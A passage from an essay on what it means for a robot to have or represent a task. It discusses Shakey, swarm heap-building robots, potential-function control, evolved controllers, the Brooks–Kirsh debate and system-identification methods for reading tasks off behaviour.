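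Shakey met Bickhard's condition only some of the time. Bickhard says that standard symbol-manipulating systems fail it because they process inputs without any essential loop from their outputs back to their inputs. PLANEX's checks between Shakey's actions formed such a loop when new sensor readings had updated the model, but not when a routine had simply recorded a success.

A goal also goes wrong differently from a belief because, as Ward explains, directive content is satisfied or unsatisfied, while descriptive content is true or false. The goal-directed mower meets Bickhard's condition for its goal, since it can detect that the grass is still too long, but it cannot detect that the designer mistyped the target.

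### Unity of purpose

Suppose a robot mower stores two goals, short grass and a full battery. On its way to the charger, it passes some long grass and turns back to cut it. The battery reading then sends it towards the charger again, and it shuttles between the two until its battery runs out. Each goal guides the mower's behaviour and could pass the tests of use, grounding and error, but it would be strange to say that the mower was working on the task of keeping the field's grass short.

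*Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) explains why the representation-based account can overlook such cases. An *instrumentalist* about representation, such as Daniel Dennett with his intentional stance, holds that having a goal consists in showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Behaviour that keeps undoing itself doesn't form the right pattern, so instrumentalism already requires some coherence. A *realist* holds that goals are real internal states, which allows a system to have any number of goals that undermine one another.

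Shea concludes that realists must add coherence to their account of what makes a system an agent. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and who needs to weigh these fairly consistently, since sacrificing one for the other and then reversing the choice a moment later defeats both. He also argues that the danger of a system defeating its own goals grows as it gets better at pursuing them, because it has more ways to undo its own work.

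Not every realist account mentions unity of purpose. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* assesses agency by goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the surroundings directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Long-term planning would probably make behaviour more coherent, but Dung doesn't list unity of purpose itself.

Shea's condition can allow for people who are often incoherent but still agents, because he accepts that substantial incoherence is normal in human action and treats unity as a matter of degree. A more serious limitation is that his condition concerns agents, while the other conditions concern single states. The shuttling mower contains a representation of short grass, but examining that state alone can't show whether the *robot* has singled out short grass as its task. That depends on what happens when the state competes with the others. This is easy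 to miss with a robot like Shakey, which worked on one goal at a time.

### Riegler's case against designed purposes

Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, argues that in the machines people have designed so far, purpose lies only in an observer's descriptions: "The artifact itself has as few goals as a mathematical formula." Physicists use the law of gravitation to calculate a force from two masses and a distance, and nobody thinks the equation has a goal. Riegler suggests that we credit complex machines with purposes because we can't see how they work.

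Riegler finds the same mistake in simulations of life, where he calls it the *PacMan syndrome*. A programmer creates agents that approach "food" and avoid "enemies". An animal has to find out which things are edible and which are dangerous, but the simulated agent skips this step because its input is already sorted into categories that make sense only to the programmer. In an earlier discussion of understanding, Riegler describes Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to cues from his audience, and only the spectators took his taps as answers to sums.

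The "food" example shows less than it seems to. Suppose the programmer renames "food" X17. If contact with X17 restores the energy the agent needs to keep running, then X17 does for the agent part of what food does for an animal, whatever the programmer calls it or understands by the word. The objection still holds only in that the programmer, rather than the agent, arranged for X17 to matter.

Riegler does emphasize the origin of goals. He holds that cognitive systems build up their goals through development and evolution, whereas a designer defines a machine's components and their relations before it starts to work, so the designer's goal always drives the result. But in a note on Clever Hans, he adds that it makes no sense to speak of goal-directed behaviour, because horses don't deliberately and consciously set goals. As a general standard, this would be too strict, because it would deny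 goals to most animals as well as robots, even though animals have the developmental history that robots are supposed to lack.

Without that note, Riegler's argument leaves room for some robots. He sees no reason why artefacts can't have developmental histories, and he allows that even computer programs may become embodied, which for him means gaining competence in the environment in which they developed. His argument is therefore about hand-designed machines, and it might not apply to a robot that learned its categories over a long time.

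Even then, the emphasis on history has the awkward consequence that two robots with the same internal states can differ in whether they have goals of their own. Suppose one mower spends a year learning in a garden, and a technician copies everything it has learned into a second, identical mower. Both contain the same states and will respond in the same way to the same grass. If goals depend on development, the first has goals of its own and the second does not. The same issue arises for accounts that ground symbols in their causal history. A defender of the representation-based account who cares about what currently guides the robot would treat the two mowers alike, and Riegler's argument gives no reason to think this is wrong.

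### Whose goal is it?

Riegler's worry about the designer's goal is easier to address by asking whose goal it is. Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, observes that roboticists use "autonomy" for the independent performance of tasks, while philosophers use it for the capacity to choose one's own goals, so the two groups misunderstand each other. He proposes asking what makes a goal one's own.

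His answer is the body and the ongoing effort to keep it stable. *Autonomy* (2007), a blog post that discusses his paper, gives the example of a robot that regulates its energy level. The robot didn't choose this goal and isn't free to ignore it, but the goal matters to the robot's own success or failure. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) also draws on the nature of living things to explain what could make a robot's interactions with the world meaningful for it.

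In Haselager's view, a mower could own the goal of recharging but not the goal of short grass, because it runs equally well whether the grass is short or long. A designer could try to connect the two goals by unlocking the charger only when the grass is short, so that the mower would have to cut the grass to keep running.

But the representation-based account doesn't depend on this device. A gardener who cares only about the wages can still know how short the client wants the grass and use that knowledge to do the job. Similarly, a robot might represent a task that isn't its own in Haselager's sense. Ownership bears on whether the robot has a stake in the result, which is separate from whether it represents the result.

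### Reading a goal out of a simulated arm

Most of these arguments concern imaginary or hand-programmed robots. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, let a simulated robot arm develop internal variables and then measured what they encoded. They define a goal as a set of equally acceptable states of the world that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. They also argue that a goal is useless without *self-detection*, a way of registering the effects of one's own actions in the same terms as the goal.

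Their method starts from a reward function, a numerical score for each combination of a context c and an action a, and rewrites it as

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here h(c) is the goal for context c and f(a) is the outcome of action a, both expressed as points in the same internal space. The first term is greatest when the two points coincide. The other two terms account for any part of the reward that depends only on the context or only on the action.

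Rolf and Asada prove that one can rewrite any reward function in this way, at least to a close approximation, and in infinitely many ways. They present this as a sign of how general the method is. It also means that being able to describe a robot's rewards in terms of goals is no evidence that the robot has goals. To find out whether it does, one has to examine what the robot has learned and how it uses what it has learned.

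The arm had three joints and moved in a flat scene containing one object. Its reward measured how much visually striking detail it could take in at once, which turned out to be greatest when the hand and the object were close together. The reward had no term for touching the object. The arm received as context the object's coordinates, the previous coordinates of its hand and two numbers that were pure noise. It learned two internal numbers for the goal and two for the outcome of its action. It then practised reaching these internal goals through a further learning procedure.

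To see what the internal numbers encoded, Rolf and Asada found the best linear conversion L from an internal pair x̂ to the real position x, and calculated

error = √E[‖L(x̂) − x‖²] / √Var[x]

An error of 0 means the real position can be recovered perfectly, and an error of 1 is equivalent to guessing the average position every time. Over five runs of a million samples each, the error settled at about 0.2 for the hand and about 0.05 for the object. When the researchers turned off the random variation used for exploration, the trained arm touched the object with its hand every time.

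By Rolf and Asada's formula, the unexplained share of the variance in the hand's position is the square of the error. An error of 0.2 therefore leaves 0.04 unexplained, which means the internal numbers explain 96% of the variance, not 80% as Rolf and Asada say.

A *decoding* result like this shows only that information about the hand and the object is present inside the system in a simple form. At the start of training, the error for the hand was well below 1, although the self-detection was still random. This was because the arm stayed close to a single posture, so even random numbers could partly predict where the hand was. Later, once the arm had learned to reach, the hand went wherever the object was, so anything that encoded one position would also help to predict the other.

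Rolf and Asada point out that the arm touched nearby objects with the inner part of its hand and distant ones with the outer part. It had no need to encode the centre of the hand, which was what they were measuring. Some of the remaining error for the hand may therefore reflect a mismatch between their category, "hand position", and what the arm had learned to track.

Decoding also can't show that a system uses what it encodes. We know this arm uses its goal numbers because the program passes them to the part that chooses the joint angles. In a trained network, a researcher might decode a position that nothing else in the network uses, like the voltage in the loose wire. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene in a system to distinguish stored goals from the mere appearance of goals. For the arm, one could overwrite the goal numbers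 and see whether it reached for the new place.

The arm does fairly well on error, since it learned from the difference between predicted and received reward. It does less well on grounding, because Rolf and Asada gave it the object's coordinates ready-made, as Riegler's programmers do with "food", although it still had to learn which of its six input numbers mattered. Rolf and Asada end by asking whether the goals are the robot's "own". By Haselager's standard they are not, because the arm would keep running even if it never touched anything.

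It is less clear that the arm represents a *task*. Its reward did not specify reaching, but the arm learned to reach anyway. Suppose a designer had chosen the same reward hoping the arm would learn to push the object out of view. The decoder would recover the same numbers with the same accuracy, but they would encode a goal that was not the designer's task.

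## Robots that achieve a task they do not represent

Rolf and Asada's arm may have represented something other than its designer's task. A robot can also achieve its designer's task without representing it at all. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, describe a walking machine from Cornell University as an extreme case. It has legs with knees but no electronics, and gravity alone carries it down a shallow slope in a strikingly human walk. They warn that anyone who saw only the walk might suppose that the machine represents walking internally.

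Robots that gather scattered objects into heaps are a better test than walking robots, because a designer usually wants a result rather than a behaviour, and anyone can count the heaps. In McFarland's terms, these robots are goal-seeking systems, since their structure moves them towards a goal they do not represent.

### Heaps from an avoidance rule

In 1996 Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst reported an experiment with small robots called Didabots. Each had two infrared sensors, which respond to infrared light reflected from nearby surfaces. One pointed diagonally forward to the left and the other to the right, so according to Riegler the robots could not detect anything directly in front of them. A very simple neural network linked the sensors to the wheels and implemented a single rule, which was to turn away from the side that was stimulated.

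The researchers put the robots in a walled arena with styrofoam cubes scattered at random. Pfeifer and Scheier explain what happened next:

1. A cube to one side of the robot stimulates the sensor on that side, and the robot turns away. This is obstacle avoidance, which is what the rule was for.
2. A cube straight ahead lies in the gap between the two sensors' fields. Neither sensor responds, so the robot drives on and pushes the cube in front of it.
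3. The robot goes on pushing until it passes close enough to a second cube on one side. The rule then turns the robot away, and the first cube stays behind next to the second.
4. Two cubes together make it more likely that a robot will leave a third one there. Nothing inside the robots has changed, but the arena has.

After about 20 minutes, the cubes stood in a few heaps or along the wall. The title of Maris and te Boekhorst's paper attributes the heaps to "behavioral error". Driving into a cube is an error under the avoidance rule, but the heaps would not form without it.

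Pfeifer and Scheier say that the robots contain no mechanism for clustering and no representation of cubes, pushing or clusters. This is a strong claim because they use "representation" in the weak sense of covariation. A robot does represent surfaces on its left in this sense, because its left sensor covaries with them. But no part of the network varies with the number or size of the heaps.

### Eighty-one pucks in one pile

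The Didabots' designers could have got their result with the cubes by luck. In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994) first chose the result they wanted, which was to gather scattered objects into a single pile, and then built robots to produce it. They were imitating ants, which collect dead nestmates into cemeteries.

Their arena was a square with sides of 2.5 metres, and 81 round pucks, each four centimetres across, stood on a regular grid inside it. Each robot had a C-shaped gripper at the front for pushing pucks, a switch that closed when the gripper was pushing three or more, and two infrared sensors for obstacles. The pucks were too low for these sensors to detect. A robot had only three behaviours:

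- **Driving.** It moves in a straight line unless a sensor or the switch is active.
- **Avoiding.** If it detects a wall or another robot, it turns away through a random angle, keeping any pucks it is pushing. This takes priority over dropping.
- **Dropping.** If the switch closes, it reverses for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and then turns through a random angle.

At first the robots scoop up single pucks and leave them in threes. Some of these small clusters then grow quickly as robots knock pucks off one cluster and leave them at another. Eventually two or three large clusters remain, and the robots move a puck or two at a time between them until only one cluster is left.

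The last stage is puzzling, because the switch cannot distinguish three pucks from eighty. Beckers and colleagues found the explanation in the geometry of collisions. What a collision does to a cluster depends on how many pucks the robot is already pushing and how squarely it hits:

| Pucks in the gripper | Glancing collision | Squarer collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | The robot takes away one or two pucks | No change |
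| One | The robot takes away one puck | The robot adds its puck |
| Two | The robot adds both pucks | The robot adds both pucks |

Because the robots turn at random, their paths cross the arena more or less evenly, and they run into a wide cluster more often than a narrow one. A cluster's radius grows with the square root of the number of pucks, so a cluster of 36 has twice the radius of a cluster of nine. A robot pushing two pucks is therefore about twice as likely to run into the larger cluster and leave the pucks there. A cluster's losses depend on a thin strip at its edge, which becomes slightly thinner as the cluster grows. Large clusters therefore gain more pucks and lose fewer than small ones. Because there are only 81 pucks, the large clusters can grow only if the small ones shrink.

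Beckers and colleagues report that they were initially surprised when a single pile formed. They had built the robots to produce that result, but they worked out why the design succeeded only after watching it. The robots kept going after the pile was complete, knocking pucks off and bringing them back. PLANEX could stop Shakey because it had a description of the finished state to check. These robots had no such description, so the experimenters had to decide when the job was done.

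The team ran the experiment three times with each group size from one to five robots, and groups of three were fastest on average. In a separate test, adding a fourth robot to a group of three caused just over 100 more encounters between robots in 20 minutes. Each encounter occupied two robots for about four seconds, so the extra encounters took up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of work the fourth robot could contribute. Robots that met beside a cluster could also break it up as they turned away from each other.

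### Changing the sensors, the blocks or the arena

If the Didabots' sensors are moved to the front, the robots avoid the cubes most of the time and no longer form heaps, even though the network is identical. This is evidence that the rule alone doesn't produce the heaps. Shakey would also have failed if someone had turned its camera to face backwards, but an engineer could still have identified its task by reading the goal sentence. An engineer who examined a Didabot with misplaced sensors would find nothing inside it to indicate that it was meant to form heaps.

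The size of the blocks matters for the same reason. If a cube were wide enough to reach into one of the sensor fields, the robot would turn away before it could push the cube. In the other experiment, taller pucks would register as obstacles, and the robots would avoid them instead of collecting them. Pfeifer and Scheier make a similar point about scale with Herbert Simon's example of an ant that takes a winding path across a beach. If the ant were a hundred times larger and followed the same rules, it would walk in a nearly straight line, because the pebbles would no longer be obstacles.

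The arena's walls also affect the result. A round robot has great difficulty moving a cube away from a wall, so a cube that ends up there usually stays. Maris and te Boekhorst counted such cubes as lost. Someone who wanted the middle of the floor clear would count them as successes, though the robots' behaviour would be the same.

Beckers and colleagues wanted the pile in a particular place, so they put a large saucer there as a seed, and three robots built the pile around it in 126 minutes. They then tried a plate and a saucer together to see which one the pile would form around. When they ended the trial after five hours, most of the pucks stood in one cluster with the plate lying on it, and the robots were slowly pushing the saucer the same way. Nobody had planned for the dishes to move. Shakey could be made to deliver a box somewhere else by changing a room's name in the goal sentence,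 whereas moving the puck robots' pile meant putting a dish on the floor, which worked reliably only while the dish stayed in place.

### Where is the task?

The *designer's plan* can specify a pile as the result, but it doesn't explain how the pile forms. Beckers and colleagues had such a plan before they had a robot, and they were still surprised. The Didabots' rule was written for avoiding obstacles, not for making a pile.

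A robot's body does some of what one might expect a program to do. Pfeifer and Scheier give the example of the housefly. When a fly moves forward, objects to its side sweep across its view faster than objects near the front. The segments of its eye are more closely spaced towards the front, so a point at a given distance takes the same time to cross each one, and the fly needs no circuit to correct for the difference in speed. The position of a Didabot's sensors similarly separates the cubes it pushes from the cubes it avoids, without any part of its network having to classify them, although in an empty arena the same body would only avoid walls.

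The arena stores the progress made so far. Beckers and colleagues use the term *stigmergy*, which the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 for the way termites coordinate their building, with the work already done prompting the next piece of work. A cluster influences where later pucks end up, so the robots need no memory of their own and no messages to one another. Beckers and colleagues suggest thinking of the environment as an external memory. The arena records what has happened, but a half-built pile doesn't specify that there should be only one pile.

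The remaining way to identify the task is by the *observer's description*. Pfeifer and Scheier themselves write that the robots with moved sensors "will no longer clean up", although only a person would describe the robots' behavior as cleaning up.

The question of where the task is located is confusing because the wanted result exists in somebody's plan, while the causes that produce it are spread over the robot's body, its rule and the arena. On the representation-based account, a robot can therefore be reliable at a job that isn't its task. On the performance-based account, the Didabots' task is heap-building because that is what they achieve. But they also line the walls with cubes, and only a person's success criterion makes one of these the task and the other a side effect.

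### A task in the shape of a function

In these experiments the designers had to find a suitable combination of body, rule and arena. Koditschek (1992), in *Task Encoding*, looked for a systematic way to write a task directly into the equations that govern a robot's motion. Engineers had usually kept planning and control separate. *Robot Planning and Control Via Potential Functions* describes planning as having belonged to geometry and logic, and control to engineering analysis.

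The method assigns a number φ(x) to every position x the robot could occupy. One can picture φ as the height of a landscape whose lowest point is the goal and whose obstacles are steep peaks. The gradient ∇φ points in the direction in which the height increases fastest, and the robot moves the opposite way:

u = −∇φ(x)

Here u is the velocity the controller commands. Rimon and Koditschek (1988) looked for functions of this kind that would guide a point-sized robot past any finite number of round obstacles to any chosen destination.

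A simplified example has one goal and one obstacle. Put the goal g at (0, 0), and a round post with a radius r of 2 metres at o = (7, 0). Let

β(x) = ‖x − o‖² − r²

φ(x) = ‖x − g‖² / √β(x)

The quantity β measures clearance: it is zero at the surface of the post and grows with distance from it. The height φ is therefore zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and unlimited as the robot nears the post. Differentiating gives

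u = [‖x − g‖²(x − o) − 2β(x)(x − g)] / β(x)^(3/2)

The first term in the square brackets pushes the robot away from the post, and the second pulls it towards the goal. Dividing by β(x)^(3/2) changes the robot's speed but not its direction, so the table omits that step.

| Position | Push from the post | Pull to the goal | Sum | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), between goal and post | (−48, 0) | (−40, 0) | (−88, 0) | Straight to the goal |
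| (15, 1), behind the post and slightly to one side | (1808, 226) | (−1830, −122) | (−22, 104) | Mostly sideways, to get round the post |
| (12, 0), directly behind the post | (720, 0) | (−504, 0) | (216, 0) | Backs away |
| (15, 0), directly behind the post | (1800, 0) | (−1800, 0) | (0, 0) | Stands still |

A robot that starts at (15, 1) goes round the post and reaches the goal without ever computing a route. A robot that starts exactly on the line behind the post gets stuck at (15, 0). Any smooth φ must have at least one such point, because an obstacle leaves a hole in the space where the robot can move. But a line has no area, so a random starting position has zero probability of falling on it, and even a tiny sideways nudge would free a stuck robot. Koditschek therefore claims that the robot reaches its goal "with probability one", without further intervention by a "higher level planner".

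Whether φ is a representation depends on how an engineer builds it into the robot. If the robot's computer evaluates the formula, the coordinates of g are stored in its memory. Changing them sends the robot to a different place, and if they stay the same, the robot reaches the same place by different paths from different starting points. The stored coordinates therefore satisfy Ward's conditions for a directive state. Like Shakey, this robot represents its task, although it does no planning. *Toward a Science of Robot Planning and Control* describes a "sophisticated representation" that would encode the task, the environment and the robot's capabilities together.

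The engineer could instead compute u in advance for every square centimetre of floor and store only this table of velocities. The goal would no longer appear in memory, though anyone could find it by following the velocities to the point where they all lead. To move the goal, the engineer would have to replace most of the table. Or the engineer could mould the floor into the shape of φ and let a ball roll slowly down it through thick oil. The ball would follow nearly the same path with nothing inside it. The original robot represents its goal, the robot with the table is hard to classify, and the ball represents nothing. The same mathematical description of the task fits all three, and an observer who recorded only their paths could not tell them apart.

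If someone moves the post, the ball and the table-driven robot will still swerve around its old position and may run into it in its new one. The robot with the formula will do the same unless its sensors update o.

### The robot that approached a triangle

A designer can also specify what a swarm of robots should achieve and have a computer try out controllers until one achieves it. Gauci used this kind of automatic search in a doctoral thesis on swarms of very simple robots to find controllers that produce a desired group behaviour. The robots need no arithmetic, and no memory while running, because each sensor reading leads directly to a motor command.

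In the early 1990s, Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design controllers for a robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to approach a white triangle on a dark wall and stay away from a white rectangle on the same wall. A program randomly varied each controller's neural network and the positions of the small patches of the camera image that the network received as input. It kept the variants that scored best at the task.

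The successful controller relied on only two patches of the image, at different heights, rather than detecting three corners or three sides as an engineer might have expected. As the robot turned on the spot, the upright side of the rectangle crossed both patches at about the same moment. The sloping side of the triangle crossed one before the other, so one patch was briefly bright while the other was dark. The robot drove forward when the patches differed in this way and mostly kept turning otherwise.

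The evolved sensors therefore responded to a slanted edge between light and dark. Only the triangle had such an edge on that wall, so this response was enough to distinguish it. A white parallelogram would probably have attracted the robot too, but an upside-down triangle might not have, since its edges slope the other way. The triangle was specified only in the score that the researchers used to select controllers, and the robot never received that score.

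The triangle robot's turning was also important, because without it the order in which the patches changed would not have been informative. Pfeifer and Scheier describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi (1996) that shows how hard it can be to recognize objects from stationary readings. Nolfi recorded a small robot's six infrared sensors in front of walls and small cylinders, at 180 orientations and 20 distances, and trained networks to tell the two apart. The simplest network classified 22% of the patterns correctly, and networks with an extra layer managed 35%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the test must have allowed for answers that counted as neither. Pfeifer and Scheier argue that a robot can make such problems much easier by moving, because its own movement produces more regular sensor readings.

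### How far can a robot get without concepts?

Brooks built a research programme on robots of this kind. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, summarises his position before criticising it. Brooks held that most intelligent behaviour, perhaps 97% of what people do, needs almost no symbolic representation. He thought a designer should divide behaviour into activities such as wandering, avoiding obstacles and collecting cans, and give each one only the sensing it requires. The robot can use the world as an external memory, consulting it when needed. The difficult part is determining which activity takes control when, and the designer settles this by wiring in a fixed order of priority. For example, a can-collecting robot might start moving its hand whenever its view stops shifting and a streak of red appears. The robot seems to choose between goals, but it never predicts the results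 of its actions.

A conventional robot has to sense, build a model, reason about it, act and replan. Beckers and colleagues, who adopted Brooks's approach, thought it impossible to do all this fast enough in a changing environment. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took far longer to produce insects than to get from insects to people. He inferred that perceiving and acting are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is comparatively easy to add.

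Kirsh doubted that success with insect-like robots justified conclusions about people. Brooks's robots had many wires whose signals covaried with features of the world, so if covariation is enough for representation, Brooks relied on representations too. Kirsh therefore asked how much a robot can do without *concepts*, rather than without representations. A creature with the concept "red" can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider that something else might be red.

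He conceded a good deal to Brooks. A jigsaw puzzle requires less thought than it seems to, because a player can simply try a piece to see whether it fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. A robot might recognise doors from two opposite corners alone, provided that it stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. The triangle robot's use of a slanted edge is a similar shortcut, which also works only under certain conditions.

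Kirsh concluded that such behaviour works only where the robot can perceive enough cues from its own position and no action does irreversible harm later. The heap-building experiments support this. A puck robot that breaks up a cluster loses only time, because it or another robot will collect the pucks again. The Didabots' method fails when a robot pushes a cube against the wall, because the robot cannot easily undo this.

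Kirsh listed activities beyond this limit that seem to need concepts: predicting what other agents will do, preparing for events outside the range of the senses, following a recipe, working out how much paper will wrap a parcel, and creative work such as music. Even making tea for guests requires someone to count the cups beforehand and think about how the tray will balance on the way to the parlour. He answered the objection that recall and reasoning are too slow for action by arguing that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

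A defender of Brooks can dispute some of the list. The puck robots worked alongside other agents without predicting anything, because avoiding one another was enough. The robot that follows φ takes account of a post long before reaching it, without looking ahead. Kirsh allowed that a creature might be "pre-tuned to the future" in this way instead of reasoning about it. But someone has to do the tuning, and in the worked example the designer had to know where the post was, while in the Sussex experiment the researchers had to score many controllers on the wall that the robot would later face. In both cases the reasoning about the future happens beforehand, in the design or the search, and the robot can then manage without it as long as the future turns out as expected.

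Kirsh's point about advice is harder to answer. People can use a hint in the middle of a job, even from someone with a different view of the scene. Kirsh doubted that robots like Brooks's could, because nothing in their circuits would give the hint meaning. Telling the puck robots to leave the pile by the door would have no effect, since they have no state that the instruction could change and no information about their own position. A designer could add a receiver and a stored location so that the robots could take the instruction, but the stored location would then be an internal state that stands for where the pile should go.

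## Methods for reading a task off a robot's behaviour

A puck robot has no internal description of a pile, so an observer has to start from its behaviour to identify its task. The performance-based account becomes a working method once it specifies what to record, what to compute from the record and what can be concluded from the result. Roboticists have done this with equations that relate a robot's sensor readings to its movements, while philosophers and computer scientists have done it by testing how well an assumed goal predicts behaviour.

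### Replacing the program with a polynomial

In the 2000s, Ulrich Nehmzow, Roberto Iglesias, Stephen Billings and their colleagues developed a method they called *task identification*. The name comes from *system identification*, the engineering practice of building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Nehmzow, Iglesias and colleagues (2006), in *Robot learning through task identification*, describe four steps:

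1. Log the robot's sensor readings, motor responses and position.
2. Fit an equation to the relationship of interest, such as the one between sensor readings and steering.
3. Check the equation by comparing the behaviour it produces with the original behaviour.
4. Analyse the equation with standard mathematics.

The fourth step is the purpose of the method, because it lets researchers study the equation instead of the robot's program. The program may be a neural network that nobody can read, and if a person was steering the robot, there is no program.

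They use a NARMAX model, which stands for "nonlinear autoregressive moving average model with exogenous inputs". Its general form is

y(n) = f(u₁(n), …, u₁(n − Nᵤ), …, u_d(n), …, u_d(n − Nᵤ), y(n − 1), …, y(n − N_y))

- **y(n)** is the output at time step n, usually the robot's turning speed.
- **u₁ to u_d** are the d inputs, such as distances from a laser range-finder.
- **Nᵤ** is the number of earlier time steps from which the equation uses sensor readings. With four readings a second, Nᵤ = 8 gives it two seconds of history.
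- **N_y** is the number of its own earlier outputs that the equation uses.
- **f** is a polynomial in these experiments, and its degree is the highest sum of powers in any term.

The "moving average" in the name refers to additional terms for noise. Iglesias, Kyriacou and colleagues (2006), in *Route Training in Mobile Robots Through System Identification*, assumed that the noise was small and left these terms out. With two inputs, no history and a degree of two, the equation becomes

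y = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₁u₂ + c₄u₁² + c₅u₂²

Thirty inputs would give 496 terms, most of which contribute almost nothing. The researchers estimate the coefficients from half of the data and test the model on the other half. They calculate each term's *error reduction ratio*, the percentage by which the term reduces the mean squared error, and usually drop terms with a ratio below about 0.05%. For one route-following robot, this left 70 of the 496 terms.

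In *An Application of Lyapunov Stability Analysis* (2009), Akanyeti, Rañó and colleagues applied the method to a Scitos G5, a round robot 60 centimetres across that had to drive through a one-metre gap between two walls. A hand-written program drove it through the gap from 23 starting positions while the researchers logged its laser readings and turning speed every quarter of a second. They averaged the readings into 11 sectors and fitted a degree-two polynomial that computed turning speed from the current readings alone. The polynomial had 49 of the 78 possible terms.

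The researchers then let the polynomial steer the robot. The robot got through the gap in all 20 runs from the original area and in 15 of 16 runs from an area not covered by the training data. They also gave the program and the polynomial the same sensor readings from 60 runs and compared the resulting turning speeds. The rank correlation was 0.937, where 1 would mean that both put the readings in the same order from hardest left turn to hardest right.

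As Akanyeti and colleagues point out, 20 successful runs don't guarantee that the next will succeed. An equation can help because it also predicts behaviour in untried situations. *Visual Task Identification and Characterisation Using Polynomial Models* (Akanyeti, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of such a prediction with a robot that followed an orange ball. A person had steered the robot for an hour using only its camera images, and the researchers had fitted a model that converted the colours of 48 coarse pixels into a turning speed. The coefficients for green implied that the robot would turn away from a green ball. In 15 test runs it did so except when the ball was straight ahead, where nothing in the equation would make it turn either way.

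Predictions like this answer part of an earlier objection to the performance-based account. If performance includes what a robot *would* do, an observer who knows only its past behaviour must test it case by case. A fitted equation can predict many cases at once, but less reliably the more conditions differ from those in the log.

The equation can also help show which sensors the robot's controller uses. In *Model Identification and Model Analysis in Robot Training*, Iglesias, Nehmzow and Billings (2008) studied a wall-following robot whose neural network used nine of its 16 sonar sensors. They fitted a polynomial with all 16 as possible inputs and measured how much information each shared with the turning speed. Five sensors stood out, all of them among the nine, but the analysis missed the other four.

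### A task or a coupling?

Nehmzow, Iglesias and colleagues use "task" to mean the control program a robot is running, which they treat as one of three factors in its behaviour, along with its body and its environment. The 49-term polynomial identifies the task in that sense, because it closely imitates the program. If a task is instead a result that somebody wants, such as the robot being on the far side of the door, the polynomial does not identify it. The polynomial has no term for that result and gives only a *coupling* of sensors to motors, meaning a rule for how the robot moves given what it senses.

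Two controllers can perform the same task with very different couplings between sensing and movement. *Comparing Robot Controllers Through System Identification* (Nehmzow, Akanyeti and colleagues, 2006) describes two polynomial models of how to get a Magellan Pro robot through an 80-centimetre gap, one based on a hand-written program and the other on a person steering. Both models drove the robot through the gap from every starting position tested in their own training environments. When the researchers gave both models the same 3,000 sensor readings from each of four test environments, the models' turning speeds showed no significant correlation in two environments and a very low correlation in the other two.

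The two polynomials also produced different behaviour when the researchers changed the surroundings. With two gaps side by side, the polynomial based on the program often drove the robot into the wall between them. The polynomial based on the human driver used only sensors on the robot's right. It steered the robot through the right-hand gap if those sensors detected that gap, and otherwise turned the robot left towards the other. In an enclosure with no gap, the program-based polynomial kept turning the robot left, while the driver-based one made it follow the right-hand wall and run into corners.

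The researchers deliberately trained the two models in different environments, with different sensors and at different speeds, which partly explains the size of the difference. Even so, anyone who identifies the task with the coupling must say that the robot had two different tasks. The researchers called both "door traversal" because they knew what result they wanted, and neither equation contains that information.

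The coupling can also include behaviour that has nothing to do with the task. The fitted coefficients made the ball-following robot turn away from green, although its driver was only trying to follow an orange ball. The equation alone doesn't show that following orange was the task and avoiding green was an accident.

Akanyeti and colleagues came closer to the task when they simplified the door model. Instead of raw laser readings, they gave it three quantities: the distance d to the middle of the door, the angle α between the robot's heading and the direction of the door's centre, and the angle β of the robot's position from a line straight out of the door. The forward speed v and turning speed ω then needed only two terms each:

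v = d/40 + 1/10

ω = β/2 − α/4

This model imitated the original program perfectly, and its connection to a door is much easier to see. But the researchers introduced that connection when they chose the inputs. They wrote an edge-detection routine to find the gap and calculated the three quantities from it.

They next tried to make the robot pass closer to the centre of the doorway. They defined the desired end state as the middle of the doorway, where d, α and β are all zero, and looked for an equation that would bring the robot there and keep it there. The old equation didn't keep it there, because it gave a forward speed of 0.1 even when d was zero. They replaced it with v = d/10, and the median distance from the centre of the gap fell from 3.3 to 1.3 centimetres. But the new equation would have stopped the robot in the doorway, so they added an instruction to drive on at 0.1 once it arrived.

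The constant that counted as a flaw in the analysis had moved the robot through the door. The researchers could use mathematics to determine whether the robot would settle at a chosen point, but they had to decide whether settling there was success. They wanted the robot to pass through the middle of the doorway and reach the other side, and the point they had chosen suited the first aim but conflicted with the second.

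A model of this kind also has trouble with robots whose goals can change. In *Towards Modelling Complex Robot Training Tasks through System Identification*, Nehmzow, Akanyeti and Billings (2009) explain that their earlier models respond directly to sensor readings, without memory or internal states, but that sequences of dependent actions need a representation of the robot's state. A single polynomial failed for one complicated route, so they divided the robot's sensor readings into five types and fitted an equation to each. This would not be enough for Shakey, because the same camera image can precede different movements if its goal sentence changes from R1 to R3. No equation based only on the sensors can predict which movement will follow, so the observer would have to include the goal as another input, either by reading it from the robot's memory or by inferring it.

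### The intentional stance

An observer taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* starts by assuming the robot has a goal. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and senses, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves the goal given those beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with the *physical stance*, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which predicts it from what each part is supposed to do. People who play chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance. They can't work through its circuits or code during a game, but they can often predict its next move by assuming it wants to win and has noticed their undefended queen.

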